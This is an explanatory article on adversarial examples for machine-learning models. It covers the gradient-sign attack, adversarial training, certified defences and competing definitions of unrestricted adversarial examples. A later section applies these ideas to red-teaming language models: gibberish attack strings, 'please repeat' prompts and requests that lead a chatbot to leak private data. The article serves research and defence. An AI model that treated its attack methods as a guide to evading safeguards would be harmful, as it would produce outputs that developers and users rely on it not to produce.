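# Unrestricted adversarial examples

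## What is an adversarial example, and why was it first defined as a small change?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. The term dates from 2013, when image-recognition researchers used it more narrowly to mean a picture that a model handles correctly until it is changed too slightly for a person to notice, after which the model gives a wrong answer. Most of the field's attacks, defences and rankings were developed around that narrower meaning. Researchers have since also studied unrestricted adversarial examples, which need not resemble any known input.

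Adversarial examples are usually studied in classifiers, programs that take an input and output one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures used as a standard test in this field, has ten labels, including cat, ship and truck. Each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each label, then outputs the label with the highest score. The scores also depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure. This procedure runs the classifier on pictures that people have already labelled (the training data) and combines its errors into one number, the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight increases slightly. The procedure adjusts every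 weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats these steps. Afterwards, researchers measure the classifier's accuracy on test data, labelled pictures that were not used in training.

The correct label for a picture is the one people would give on looking at it, since no formula defines a cat. Researchers call this source of correct answers the oracle. For training and test data, people have already supplied the labels.

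The same gradient calculation also works on the picture. With the weights fixed, the gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the classifier's error, which is nearly all an attacker needs.

### The discovery

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two groups found the weakness independently. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues, approaching it from computer security, showed that an attacker could get malicious inputs past a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem to choose how to change them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the name "adversarial example". Their search method was slow, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it produced altered pictures that people could not tell from the originals. The same altered picture also often fooled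 several networks with different designs or training data, so the weakness could not be specific to one network.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced the computation needed for an attack from a long search to one gradient calculation per picture. One of their demonstrations used a very simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of the altered ones. The changes were fairly large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits. For a photograph and a much bigger network, a change the size of the smallest step in an ordinary image file was enough to change the label.

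### What counts as small

Write x for the original picture and x′ for the altered one. A restricted adversarial example is an x′ that the classifier gets wrong, close to an x that it gets right, where "close" means

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε (epsilon) is a limit that researchers fix in advance. All the inputs within the limit make up the ε-ball around x. This definition is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from it.

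There are several ways to measure the distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. On CIFAR-10 the customary limit is 8/255, so every colour value may move by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change in one place or small changes in many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an l2 distance of 1.0 could be one pixel changed by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 is an l2 change of about 1.7, so a defence that holds up to an l2 distance of 0.5 may well fail within the customary l-infinity limit.

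Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason for keeping ε small besides making the change invisible. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels and discard finer differences. They argued that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the camera or file format to record.

### How tiny changes add up

Why should such changes matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues proposed what they called the linear explanation, and it needs only multiplication and addition. Take a classifier that multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε, and who wants a higher total, should add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every product then moves the same way, and the total rises by

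ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the average absolute weight is m, the rise is ε·m·n. To lower the total by the same amount, reverse all the signs.

Some made-up but plausible numbers show the effect. Suppose the picture has 3,072 values, every weight has size 0.05, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value moves the total by only about 0.0016, but changing them all in the right directions moves it by about 4.8. A picture with a total of +3 then falls to −1.8, and "cat" becomes "dog", although no value has moved by more than 8 steps in 255. Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.09. So a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a pattern fitted to its weights.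 The possible shift grows with the number of values in the picture, even though the l-infinity distance stays the same.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it around any given picture for the gradient to stand in for the weights. That gives their attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

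It worked. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the pictures made this way, with high confidence.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. If a network behaves linearly around a picture, the picture and its altered version should lie in the same linear region, a set of inputs on which one linear formula describes the network exactly. In the tests, they lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the strict version of the explanation, but the arithmetic for linear classifiers still holds and the attack still works. Researchers have not agreed on why deep networks are so fragile.

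### What the attacker can see

Computing that gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights and knows everything else about the model under attack, called the target model, has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, like most people who use a commercial system over the internet. Any claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change.

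Black-box access makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Because the same altered picture often fools several networks, an attacker can train a substitute, attack it with full access, and use the resulting pictures against the real target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that a defended CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy against black-box attacks transferred from other networks, and 46% against the strongest white-box attack they tried.

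### Training against attacks, and proofs against them

That network came out of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs found by attacking it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that later work adopted. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

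minimise over θ: the average, over labelled pictures (x, y), of [ the maximum, over changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack that looks for the most damaging change within the ball, and the minimisation outside is training. In practice, the procedure alternates between the two. It attacks each training picture with several small gradient steps, moving the result back into the ball if it leaves, and then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked pictures correctly.

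The weakness is that no practical method is sure to find the inner maximum. As Brau and colleagues point out, training then reduces only a lower bound on the true worst case, and a better attack may find changes that training didn't cover. Researchers repeatedly proposed a defence and showed that it withstood the known attacks, but then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack broke it.

One answer to that cycle is a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer on a given input. Some certified defences limit how fast the model's scores can change as the input changes. If the scores, taken together, can move no further than the picture does in l2 distance, and "cat" leads the runner-up by 1, then no l2 change smaller than about 0.71 can overturn "cat". Cohen and colleagues instead used randomized smoothing, which adds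 heavy random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and takes the majority label. The larger the majority, the larger the radius within which the label provably cannot change, apart from a small, adjustable chance of error from the sampling. On ImageNet, their classifier was both correct and certified at an l2 radius of 0.5 on 49% of test pictures, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. Methods that limit how fast the scores change need no sampling, but for a long time they worked only in small networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to networks with over a billion weights.

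A certificate proves that a model gives the same answer for every picture inside the ball around the original, but it doesn't cover pictures outside the ball. It also doesn't prove that the answer is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate proves that it will make the same mistake on every picture in the ball.

### A free answer key and a common score

The small-change rule made this research much easier. To count a failure, someone has to know the correct answer, and for a brand-new picture that means asking people. If the change is small enough, the altered picture still shows what the original showed, so it keeps the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this about adversarial training, where a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. An attack can therefore run millions of times during training without anyone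 checking the results.

Fixing ε also lets researchers compare defences on one number: the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe resistance within the ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and one that made quantitative comparison possible. The public leaderboard RobustBench does the comparing with AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. Its standings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as of April 2026, include these:

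| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress, but it took more than a decade and was made on tiny pictures with ten labels. Rando and colleagues call the small-change problem a "toy" one and judge it still largely unsolved. The leaderboard's format also tends to hide the defended models' loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design on this CIFAR-10 task, and the defended ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on those pictures.

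Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, as *LiST* (2026) sets out. For one certified entry on RobustBench, the bounds are close, at 32.24% certified and 32.64% under attack, but that model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The upper bound can be looser. A variant of the leading model scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks, and a different attack lowered this to 73.10%.

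At 8/255, the assumption that a nearby picture keeps its label is evidently only roughly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the leading model, examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model, relabelled them, and by the team's criteria 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some had become a blur, and others clearly showed a different animal or object. Leaving those pictures out raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, though most of its errors remain. The exact count is uncertain because so few people did the labelling.

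An image outside the ball has no nearby labelled picture from which to copy a label. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) pointed out that earlier researchers knew the correct label only because they stayed close to a labelled picture, and they used generative models as a substitute for that closeness. A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. An image generator turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture, and some generators also accept a label, so a user can request a picture of a 7. A language model is a generative model for text, which extends a passage piece by piece according to probabilities learned from a large body of writing.

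## What exactly makes an adversarial example unrestricted?

Researchers use the word "unrestricted" in at least four ways. All four drop the fixed limit on distance from a known input, but they replace it with different conditions, so the same input can count as an unrestricted adversarial example in one paper but not in another.

### Any valid input that the model gets wrong

Song and colleagues gave the broadest definition for classifiers, and they wrote the older, restricted kind in the same notation. Let O be the set of pictures for which the oracle has an answer, which in practice means pictures that look realistic to people. Write o(x) for the oracle's label, f(x) for the classifier's label, and T for a set of labelled test pictures. As before, x is an original and x′ is the picture that the attacker submits. The restricted adversarial examples are then

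A_p = { x′ in O : some x in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′) },

and the unrestricted ones are

A_u = { x′ in O : o(x′) ≠ f(x′) }.

A_p is the set given by the familiar small-change definition, with the explicit condition that the altered picture must keep the original's correct label. A_u contains every picture that is in O and that the classifier gets wrong. Every picture in A_p meets both conditions, so A_p is a subset of A_u.

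A_u is larger than A_p because it includes pictures outside the ε-ball and also some inside it that A_p leaves out. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to pictures that altered the correct answer, according to human labellers, but not the model's answer. Suppose that a few faint strokes turn a 4 into a 9 and the classifier still outputs "4". The new picture is within ε of the original and the classifier is wrong about it, so it is in A_u. It is not in A_p, because its correct label has changed. Some of the models fooled in this way had certificates guaranteeing that their answer would stay the same under such small changes.

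These formulas also specify what to compare the classifier's new answer with, which papers often leave vague. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three candidates in the literature: the classifier's own earlier answer f(x), the correct answer for the original o(x), and the correct answer for the new input o(x′). The choice makes no difference if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to affect the correct answer. Otherwise it can matter a great deal. If an attacker redraws a 4 as a 9 and the classifier answers "9", comparing that answer with f(x) or o(x) counts the attack as successful, even though the classifier made no mistake. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that even an ideal classifier can have adversarial examples if its answers are compared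 with o(x). When there is no original, f(x) and o(x) do not exist, which leaves only o(x′). A_u uses this comparison, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it for the restricted case too.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that, under the usual small-change definition, it is unclear whether a test picture the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial version of a close neighbour it gets right. A_p avoids the question by allowing only originals that the classifier gets right. The question doesn't arise under A_u, where the test picture is in the set simply because the classifier got it wrong.

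### What "unlike the training data" means

An unrestricted adversarial example must still belong to O, so the attacker has to produce a picture that people recognise, which is hard to do from scratch. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, therefore goes too far when it describes the unrestricted attack as one that "removes all restrictions" on the examples.

Unrestricted examples are unlike the training data only in the sense that they need not be near any particular picture in it. Song and colleagues took their images from a generator that they had trained to imitate the dataset, using every available picture, including the test pictures that the classifiers under attack had never seen. The resulting handwritten digits, house numbers and faces are much like the ones in the datasets. A 7 from such a generator may be many times ε away from every 7 in the dataset, just as a new handwritten 7 would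 be.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched a standard collection of handwritten digits for the closest pair of different digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart in l2 distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moved it farther than that, by 4.8, yet the image still showed a 4.

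Song and colleagues blame both kinds of adversarial example on covariate shift, where the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data. Since their generator imitates the dataset, the shift probably comes mainly from selection. The generator's output as a whole resembles the dataset, but the attacker keeps only the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and a set made up entirely of those is very unusual even if each picture looks ordinary. The generator was also imperfect, so some pictures may have been odd in themselves.

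Pictures that really are unlike the training data are instead called fooling images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made them by running an evolutionary algorithm against a network that had learned 1,000 labels from 1.3 million photographs. The algorithm keeps an archive of the picture that has scored highest for each label. It randomly alters a picture from the archive and uses the network to score the result. The new picture replaces the archived one for any label on which it scores higher.

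Nguyen and colleagues ran this in two ways. In the first, the algorithm started from random pixels and altered them individually, producing pictures that look like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the network's median confidence in the best picture for each label was only about 22%, but for 45 of the labels the algorithm had found pictures that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. People could not recognise the objects in these pictures, including a patch of static that the network labelled a lion. In the second, a small formula turned each pixel's position into a colour, producing regular patterns, and median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Some of these patterns had a feature of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, without looking like the object. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) concludes more generally that a confident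 prediction does not imply that the input resembles the training data in any way a person would recognise.

Song and colleagues distinguish fooling images from their own unrestricted adversarial examples. In the notation above, static is not in O, so it has no correct label for the classifier to disagree with. The network still seems wrong to be almost certain that static is a lion, but if it must choose among 1,000 labels, none is correct, and the most it can do is spread its confidence thinly across them. If the task also allows the answer "none of these", static has a correct label and becomes a valid input. Whether a fooling image is an adversarial example therefore depends on how the task is defined.

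### Confident mistakes

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, needed a rule for a prize contest that left little room for dispute. The model sees a picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It makes a confident mistake if every human judge says the picture shows one of the two objects and the model names the other. "Confident" means only that the model did not abstain, and the model's designers may use any method to decide when it should. Abstaining on an attacker's picture is never a mistake, but a model that abstains on more than 20% of a set of ordinary pictures cannot enter.

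The rule is strict mainly because of how the pictures are judged. At least three people look at each picture, and it is thrown out unless all of them answer "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. Under the form's instructions, they should choose those answers only if they are confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. The object must fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off and nothing in front of it. It must also be a real bird or bicycle, or a photorealistic rendering of one, not a toy or a drawing.

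Song and colleagues used a more lenient rule than unanimity. They showed each image to five paid online workers, took the majority label as correct, and gave the workers an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. If three workers see a 4 and two see a 9, the image counts as a 4, and a classifier that labels it a 9 is wrong. The unanimity rule would exclude that image.

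Hardly anyone will dispute a confident mistake under the contest rule, but the rule covers fewer cases. A bicycle half hidden by a parked van is not eligible, for example, even though a driving system that missed it would have made a serious error. The option to abstain also narrows what counts, because a model that abstains whenever a picture looks strange makes no confident mistakes on strange pictures. The classifier in Song's formulas has to name a class for every picture, so every wrong answer counts.

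### Edits that pass as genuine

Much of the later work on images uses "unrestricted" more narrowly, for an edit to an existing photograph that may change many pixels a lot but shouldn't look like an edit. Recolouring a wall in the background is a typical case. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) complained that the literature had described the idea only loosely, and gave a definition in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people.

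It starts from an original x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The attacker applies a transformation that no norm limits in pixel space, and obtains x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. **Semantic preservation.** The label that people most often give x′ is the one that they most often give x.
2. **Attack success.** The model's label for x′ differs from that label.
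3. **Δ-imperceptibility.** People rate how modified each picture looks, and the average rating of x′ differs from the average rating of originals by at most a tolerance Δ: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 in their study. They compare edited pictures with the collection the originals came from, not with an ideal natural photograph. ImageNet contains many older pictures with low resolution and uneven lighting, so an edited picture with the same flaws passes. The same test would work for cartoons or virtual reality scenes. Because the test compares average ratings, it is easier to apply to a batch of pictures from one attack than to a single picture.

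The requirements on the original close two loopholes. Without them, an attacker could take an x that the model already gets wrong, leave it unchanged, and claim a success. An attacker could also take a picture that shows both a desk and a lamp and push the model from one valid label to the other.

However, the definition requires an original image, so it excludes the images that Song and colleagues made from scratch. Fazlija and colleagues say they left these out for simplicity. They do include attacks that limit how far an image's latent code may move, because a small change to the code can change many pixels. An attack can therefore count as unrestricted even if it obeys a strict distance limit, as long as the limit applies to the latent code and not to the pixels.

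*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) likewise holds that an unrestricted example must stay faithful to what the original showed. Requiring it to pass as unmodified too is stricter, and whether that is reasonable depends on the attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing and alter the video to get past automatic copyright checks. Their viewers can see the odd cropping and don't mind. An altered frame that gets past the check works as an attack, but it would fail the imperceptibility condition.

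### Four awkward pictures

The three definitions for classifiers give different verdicts on some simple cases.

| Picture | Song and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaltered test photograph that the model gets wrong | Counts | Counts if the judges are unanimous and the model does not abstain | Does not count |
| A rotated photograph that the model gets wrong | Counts if people still recognise the object | Counts on the same terms as above | Counts only if the model got the original right and the rotation passes as genuine |
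| Static that the model labels "lion" | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| A picture that people disagree about | Counts if most people agree on one label and the model gives another | Does not count | Counts only if the original was clear and the commonest label is unchanged |

Pixel distance can be a bad measure of how different two images look. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a photograph by a single pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Rotation has the same problem. Brown and colleagues explicitly count rotations as attacks, along with simple trial and error. Because rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, the correct label still has to be checked afterward.

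Goodfellow's photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag is a real example of an ambiguous picture. A leading image-tagging model tagged it only as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit and, though unsure, guessed that it was an apple. By majority vote, then, it is an apple and the model failed. Rules like those of the contest would reject the photograph both because the judges had doubts and because the bag was in the way. Goodfellow, who also worked on the contest, still counts it as an adversarial example. In his view the standard is correct behaviour, and human judgement is only the best available approximation to it. The object in the bag was an apple even if people misjudged it, as they do with optical illusions.

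### When any input may count

A classifier's correct answer depends on its input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a revised version of their 2025 paper, use this to explain why research on language models gave up the distance limit. If somebody swaps a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and the classifier's answer changes to "dog", the classifier is right. An attack on a classifier is interesting only if it changes the model's answer without changing the correct one. The distance limit more or less guaranteed that the correct answer would stay the same.

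Developers of language models worry about a different kind of failure as well. There are outputs that they never want, such as usable instructions for making a bomb, whatever the user typed. The two kinds of failure look like this:

- depends on the input: f(x) ≠ o(x)
- does not depend on the input: f(x) is in H, a set of harmful outputs

To check the first for a new input x, someone has to work out o(x), the right answer for that input, whereas checking the second only requires seeing the output and knowing what belongs to H. Because the second has no original answer to preserve, it doesn't need a ball around a known input.

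*DiveR-CT* (2024), a paper on automated red teaming, gives a formal version. Red teaming is the deliberate search for a system's failures, and here one language model attacks another. The attacker wants the subset of all natural-language strings to which the target's reply meets stated criteria for being unsafe. The definition doesn't refer to a known prompt or a distance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a harmful reply on one try and a harmless one on the next. This complication doesn't arise in the definitions for image classifiers.

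*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) calls the set of candidates "enormous", and the set includes plain requests. Suppose that a user directly asks a chatbot for a stranger's phone number, and the chatbot supplies a real one. The user didn't trick the chatbot, disguise the request or start from a prompt that the chatbot had handled correctly. The request still counts as an unrestricted adversarial example under the language-model definition, provided that the criteria cover leaks of private data. Song's formulas don't apply directly, because a chatbot has no fixed list of labels, but a clear standard of behaviour can replace the correct label.

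The cat-and-dog argument explains a lot, but not every language model failure. Whether a sum, a translation or a refusal to answer is wrong depends on the input. If "17 + 25" is changed to "17 + 26", the answer should change too, as it should for the cat and the dog. Anyone testing for such failures without a distance limit must again find the correct answer to each new input.

Even with harmful output, whether the model has failed depends partly on the input. Rando and colleagues consider a prompt that supplies a harmful passage and tells the model to "please repeat" it. If harmful text were a failure regardless of the prompt, a model that obeyed would have failed badly. They reasonably call this attack trivial, since the attacker already had the text and learned nothing, but that judgement requires comparing the output with the input. They conclude that there is no clear universal standard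 for which prompts count as valid attacks.

The two fields also treat nonsense inputs differently. Some automatic attacks on language models produce strings of gibberish, and researchers generally count these as successful if the reply is harmful, because a harmful reply is recognisable whatever the prompt meant. An image of static that a classifier labels a lion has no correct label, so Song's definition excludes it. Read strictly, though, the definition in *DiveR-CT* would exclude gibberish prompts too, because it covers only natural language.

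### What a deliberate attacker adds

A_u is the set of valid inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not an attacker chose them. For example, the ordinarily trained classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard gets 522 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong. If the test labels are correct, all 522 belong to A_u, though nobody chose them to fool the classifier. Similarly, under the definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer, the risk from adversarial examples becomes the ordinary error rate when the permitted change is set to zero. Intent doesn't matter in the language-model version either. A prompt that leads a chatbot to produce an insult belongs to the set even if the person who typed it only wanted a recipe.

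*Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (OpenAI, 2017) gives a well-known definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Goodfellow, who coined the term while working on the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, helped write this definition and prefers it to the original one, which was about small changes to an input. Gilmer and colleagues also adopt it, and say that an input is adversarial because of who supplied it, not because of any special property of the input.

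On this view, the same misclassified photograph can be an ordinary error or an adversarial example, depending on whether an attacker submitted it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs, either hoping that one will make the model fail or continuing until one does. They found an example among users of a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People with presumably no expertise in machine learning fooled it with, among other things, a granola bar and a traffic cone. A model whose resistance to small changes comes with lower ordinary accuracy is more exposed to this attack. The defended network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, gets 1,286 of the same 10,000 test pictures wrong.

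When someone intends to cause errors, how hard those errors are to find also matters more than how often they occur in ordinary use. If a model fails on one input in a million, a typical user may never notice. But as Goodfellow points out, an attacker who finds that input can send it every time, making the failure rate 100%. For one artificial task, Diochnos and colleagues calculated how much an attacker would need to alter inputs to cause more errors. When inputs are random strings of n zeros and ones, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, changing about 1.17 × √n digits is enough to make it wrong on half of all inputs. For strings of 10,000 digits, that is about 117. The figure doesn't carry over to photographs, which are nothing like random strings, but it shows that small changes to an input can be enough to cause an error even when the ordinary error rate is low.

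The 2017 definition also has a practical advantage. An input designed to cause a mistake counts as an adversarial example even if the model handles it correctly. Goodfellow wants this so that people can talk about a model's error rate on adversarial examples. If only successful attacks counted, as with A_u and the SCOOTER conditions, that rate would be 100% for every model.

The drawback of defining adversarial examples by intent is that nobody can tell from the pixels which of the pictures a model got wrong were chosen by an attacker. Experimenters therefore record how they searched, how many inputs they tried and how many caused a failure. In practice, they use intent to define an attempt and something like A_u to decide whether it worked. "Adversarial" then refers to the reason somebody chose the input, and "unrestricted" means they could choose any input that is valid for the task, at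 any distance from a known one.

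## Why is resisting small changes not enough?

An attacker who can submit any valid input has no obvious reason to stay close to a known one. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would be limited to small changes, and found hardly any. They concluded that most research on defences against small changes was justified on security grounds but did not address a likely attack.

### What attackers want and what they can change

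A spammer wants an advertisement to reach an inbox, and a thief wants to unlock a stolen phone. Getting a classifier to give the wrong label is only a way to achieve these goals, and an attacker who has an easier way will use it.

Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by a distance of at most ε. But real attackers usually choose their own starting input or don't have one. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch, and a message only has to get past the filter and still sell something.

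A pixel limit therefore describes a real attacker only if the attack fails when people can tell the altered input from the original, and if pixel distance matches what those people would notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that clearly met the first condition but found none. The second does not hold in general, as the one-pixel shift shows.

They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

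| Grade | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | A subtly altered stop sign, often cited but unconvincing |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A harasser posts a compromising picture of a particular person, which must still show that person |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to an observer | A voicemail that sounds innocent but makes a voice assistant unlock a security system |
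| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or still works | Malware, which has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone |

The stop sign example shows why the first grade is hard to motivate. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. A doctored licence plate is a better example, because a driver would want it to look normal to the police. But people may review the photographs from traffic cameras, and a spray that overexposes the plate would stop both them and the software from reading it.

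This part of the argument relies on a search that found no convincing counterexample, but one could still exist, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches. They also grant that an attacker can deny a less visible attack more easily and may be able to use it for longer. But they argue that an attacker who can't make an invisible change will make a visible one.

Researchers tested two attacks on the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defence against small changes on that task. One attack altered only the background and left every pixel on or near the pen strokes unchanged. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. The median number of tries before the network made a mistake was six.

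### The reply: a necessary condition that researchers can measure

An attacker who can submit any input can also submit one with a small change. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, writing that "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one". So a model that fails on small changes that don't affect the correct answer can't be safe against unrestricted attack. Small changes are also much easier to score. Goodfellow and his co-authors on the 2014 paper intended them as a toy problem of this sort, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow, also a co-author of Gilmer's, still defends such work as basic research that may help security later.

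The logic is sound, but it applies to models that never fail, and nobody has one. For an imperfect model, experiments have to show whether fewer failures on small changes mean fewer failures elsewhere, or more. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of two defended classifiers with an undefended one. The better defended model makes fewer errors overall than the undefended one only if attackers using the small-change attack are present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended model is never the best choice, however often those attackers are present.

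### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width, which is 3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. A 6 turned by 30 degrees is still plainly a 6. The attacker chooses only the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so it can try a grid of 775 combinations and keep any that causes an error, without access to the model's weights.

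| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 99.31% | 26.02% |
| Digits, adversarial training on small pixel changes | 98.65% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training on small pixel changes | 80.21% | 6.02% |

Training networks to resist small pixel changes did not make them resistant to rotations and shifts. On digits, the adversarially trained network did far worse than the ordinary one when the attacker could use both, and shifts seem to be mainly responsible. When the attacker could only shift the picture, the ordinary network kept 89.80% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 34.13%. With rotation alone, they were about equal. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, but neither would be useful against an attacker who could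 both rotate and shift the picture.

Gradient search, the usual method of attack, also worked badly here. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.69%, while picking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts lowered it to 20.13%. Gradient search reliably finds damaging inputs for small pixel changes, but for rotations and shifts it gets stuck on the many minor peaks in the loss. Testing only with gradients would therefore have made the network seem much safer than it was.

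Engstrom and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture and, at test time, taking a majority vote over several transformed copies. Worst-case accuracy rose from 26% to 98% on digits and from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. Each of these defences, against pixel changes or rotations, works mainly on the changes its designers had in mind, and an unrestricted attacker can choose others.

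### When the answer ought to change

Training against small changes can also make a model ignore changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3.

Their argument for why this happens uses ε*, the size of the smallest change that turns a given picture into a clear picture of something else. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the model gives the same answer for every picture within ε of the original.

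- If ε is larger than ε*, the ball contains a picture with a different correct label, and the model gets that picture wrong.
- If ε is no larger than ε*, the model may still fail on bigger changes that leave the label alone. With the usual norms there are plenty of those, such as noise spread over the background.

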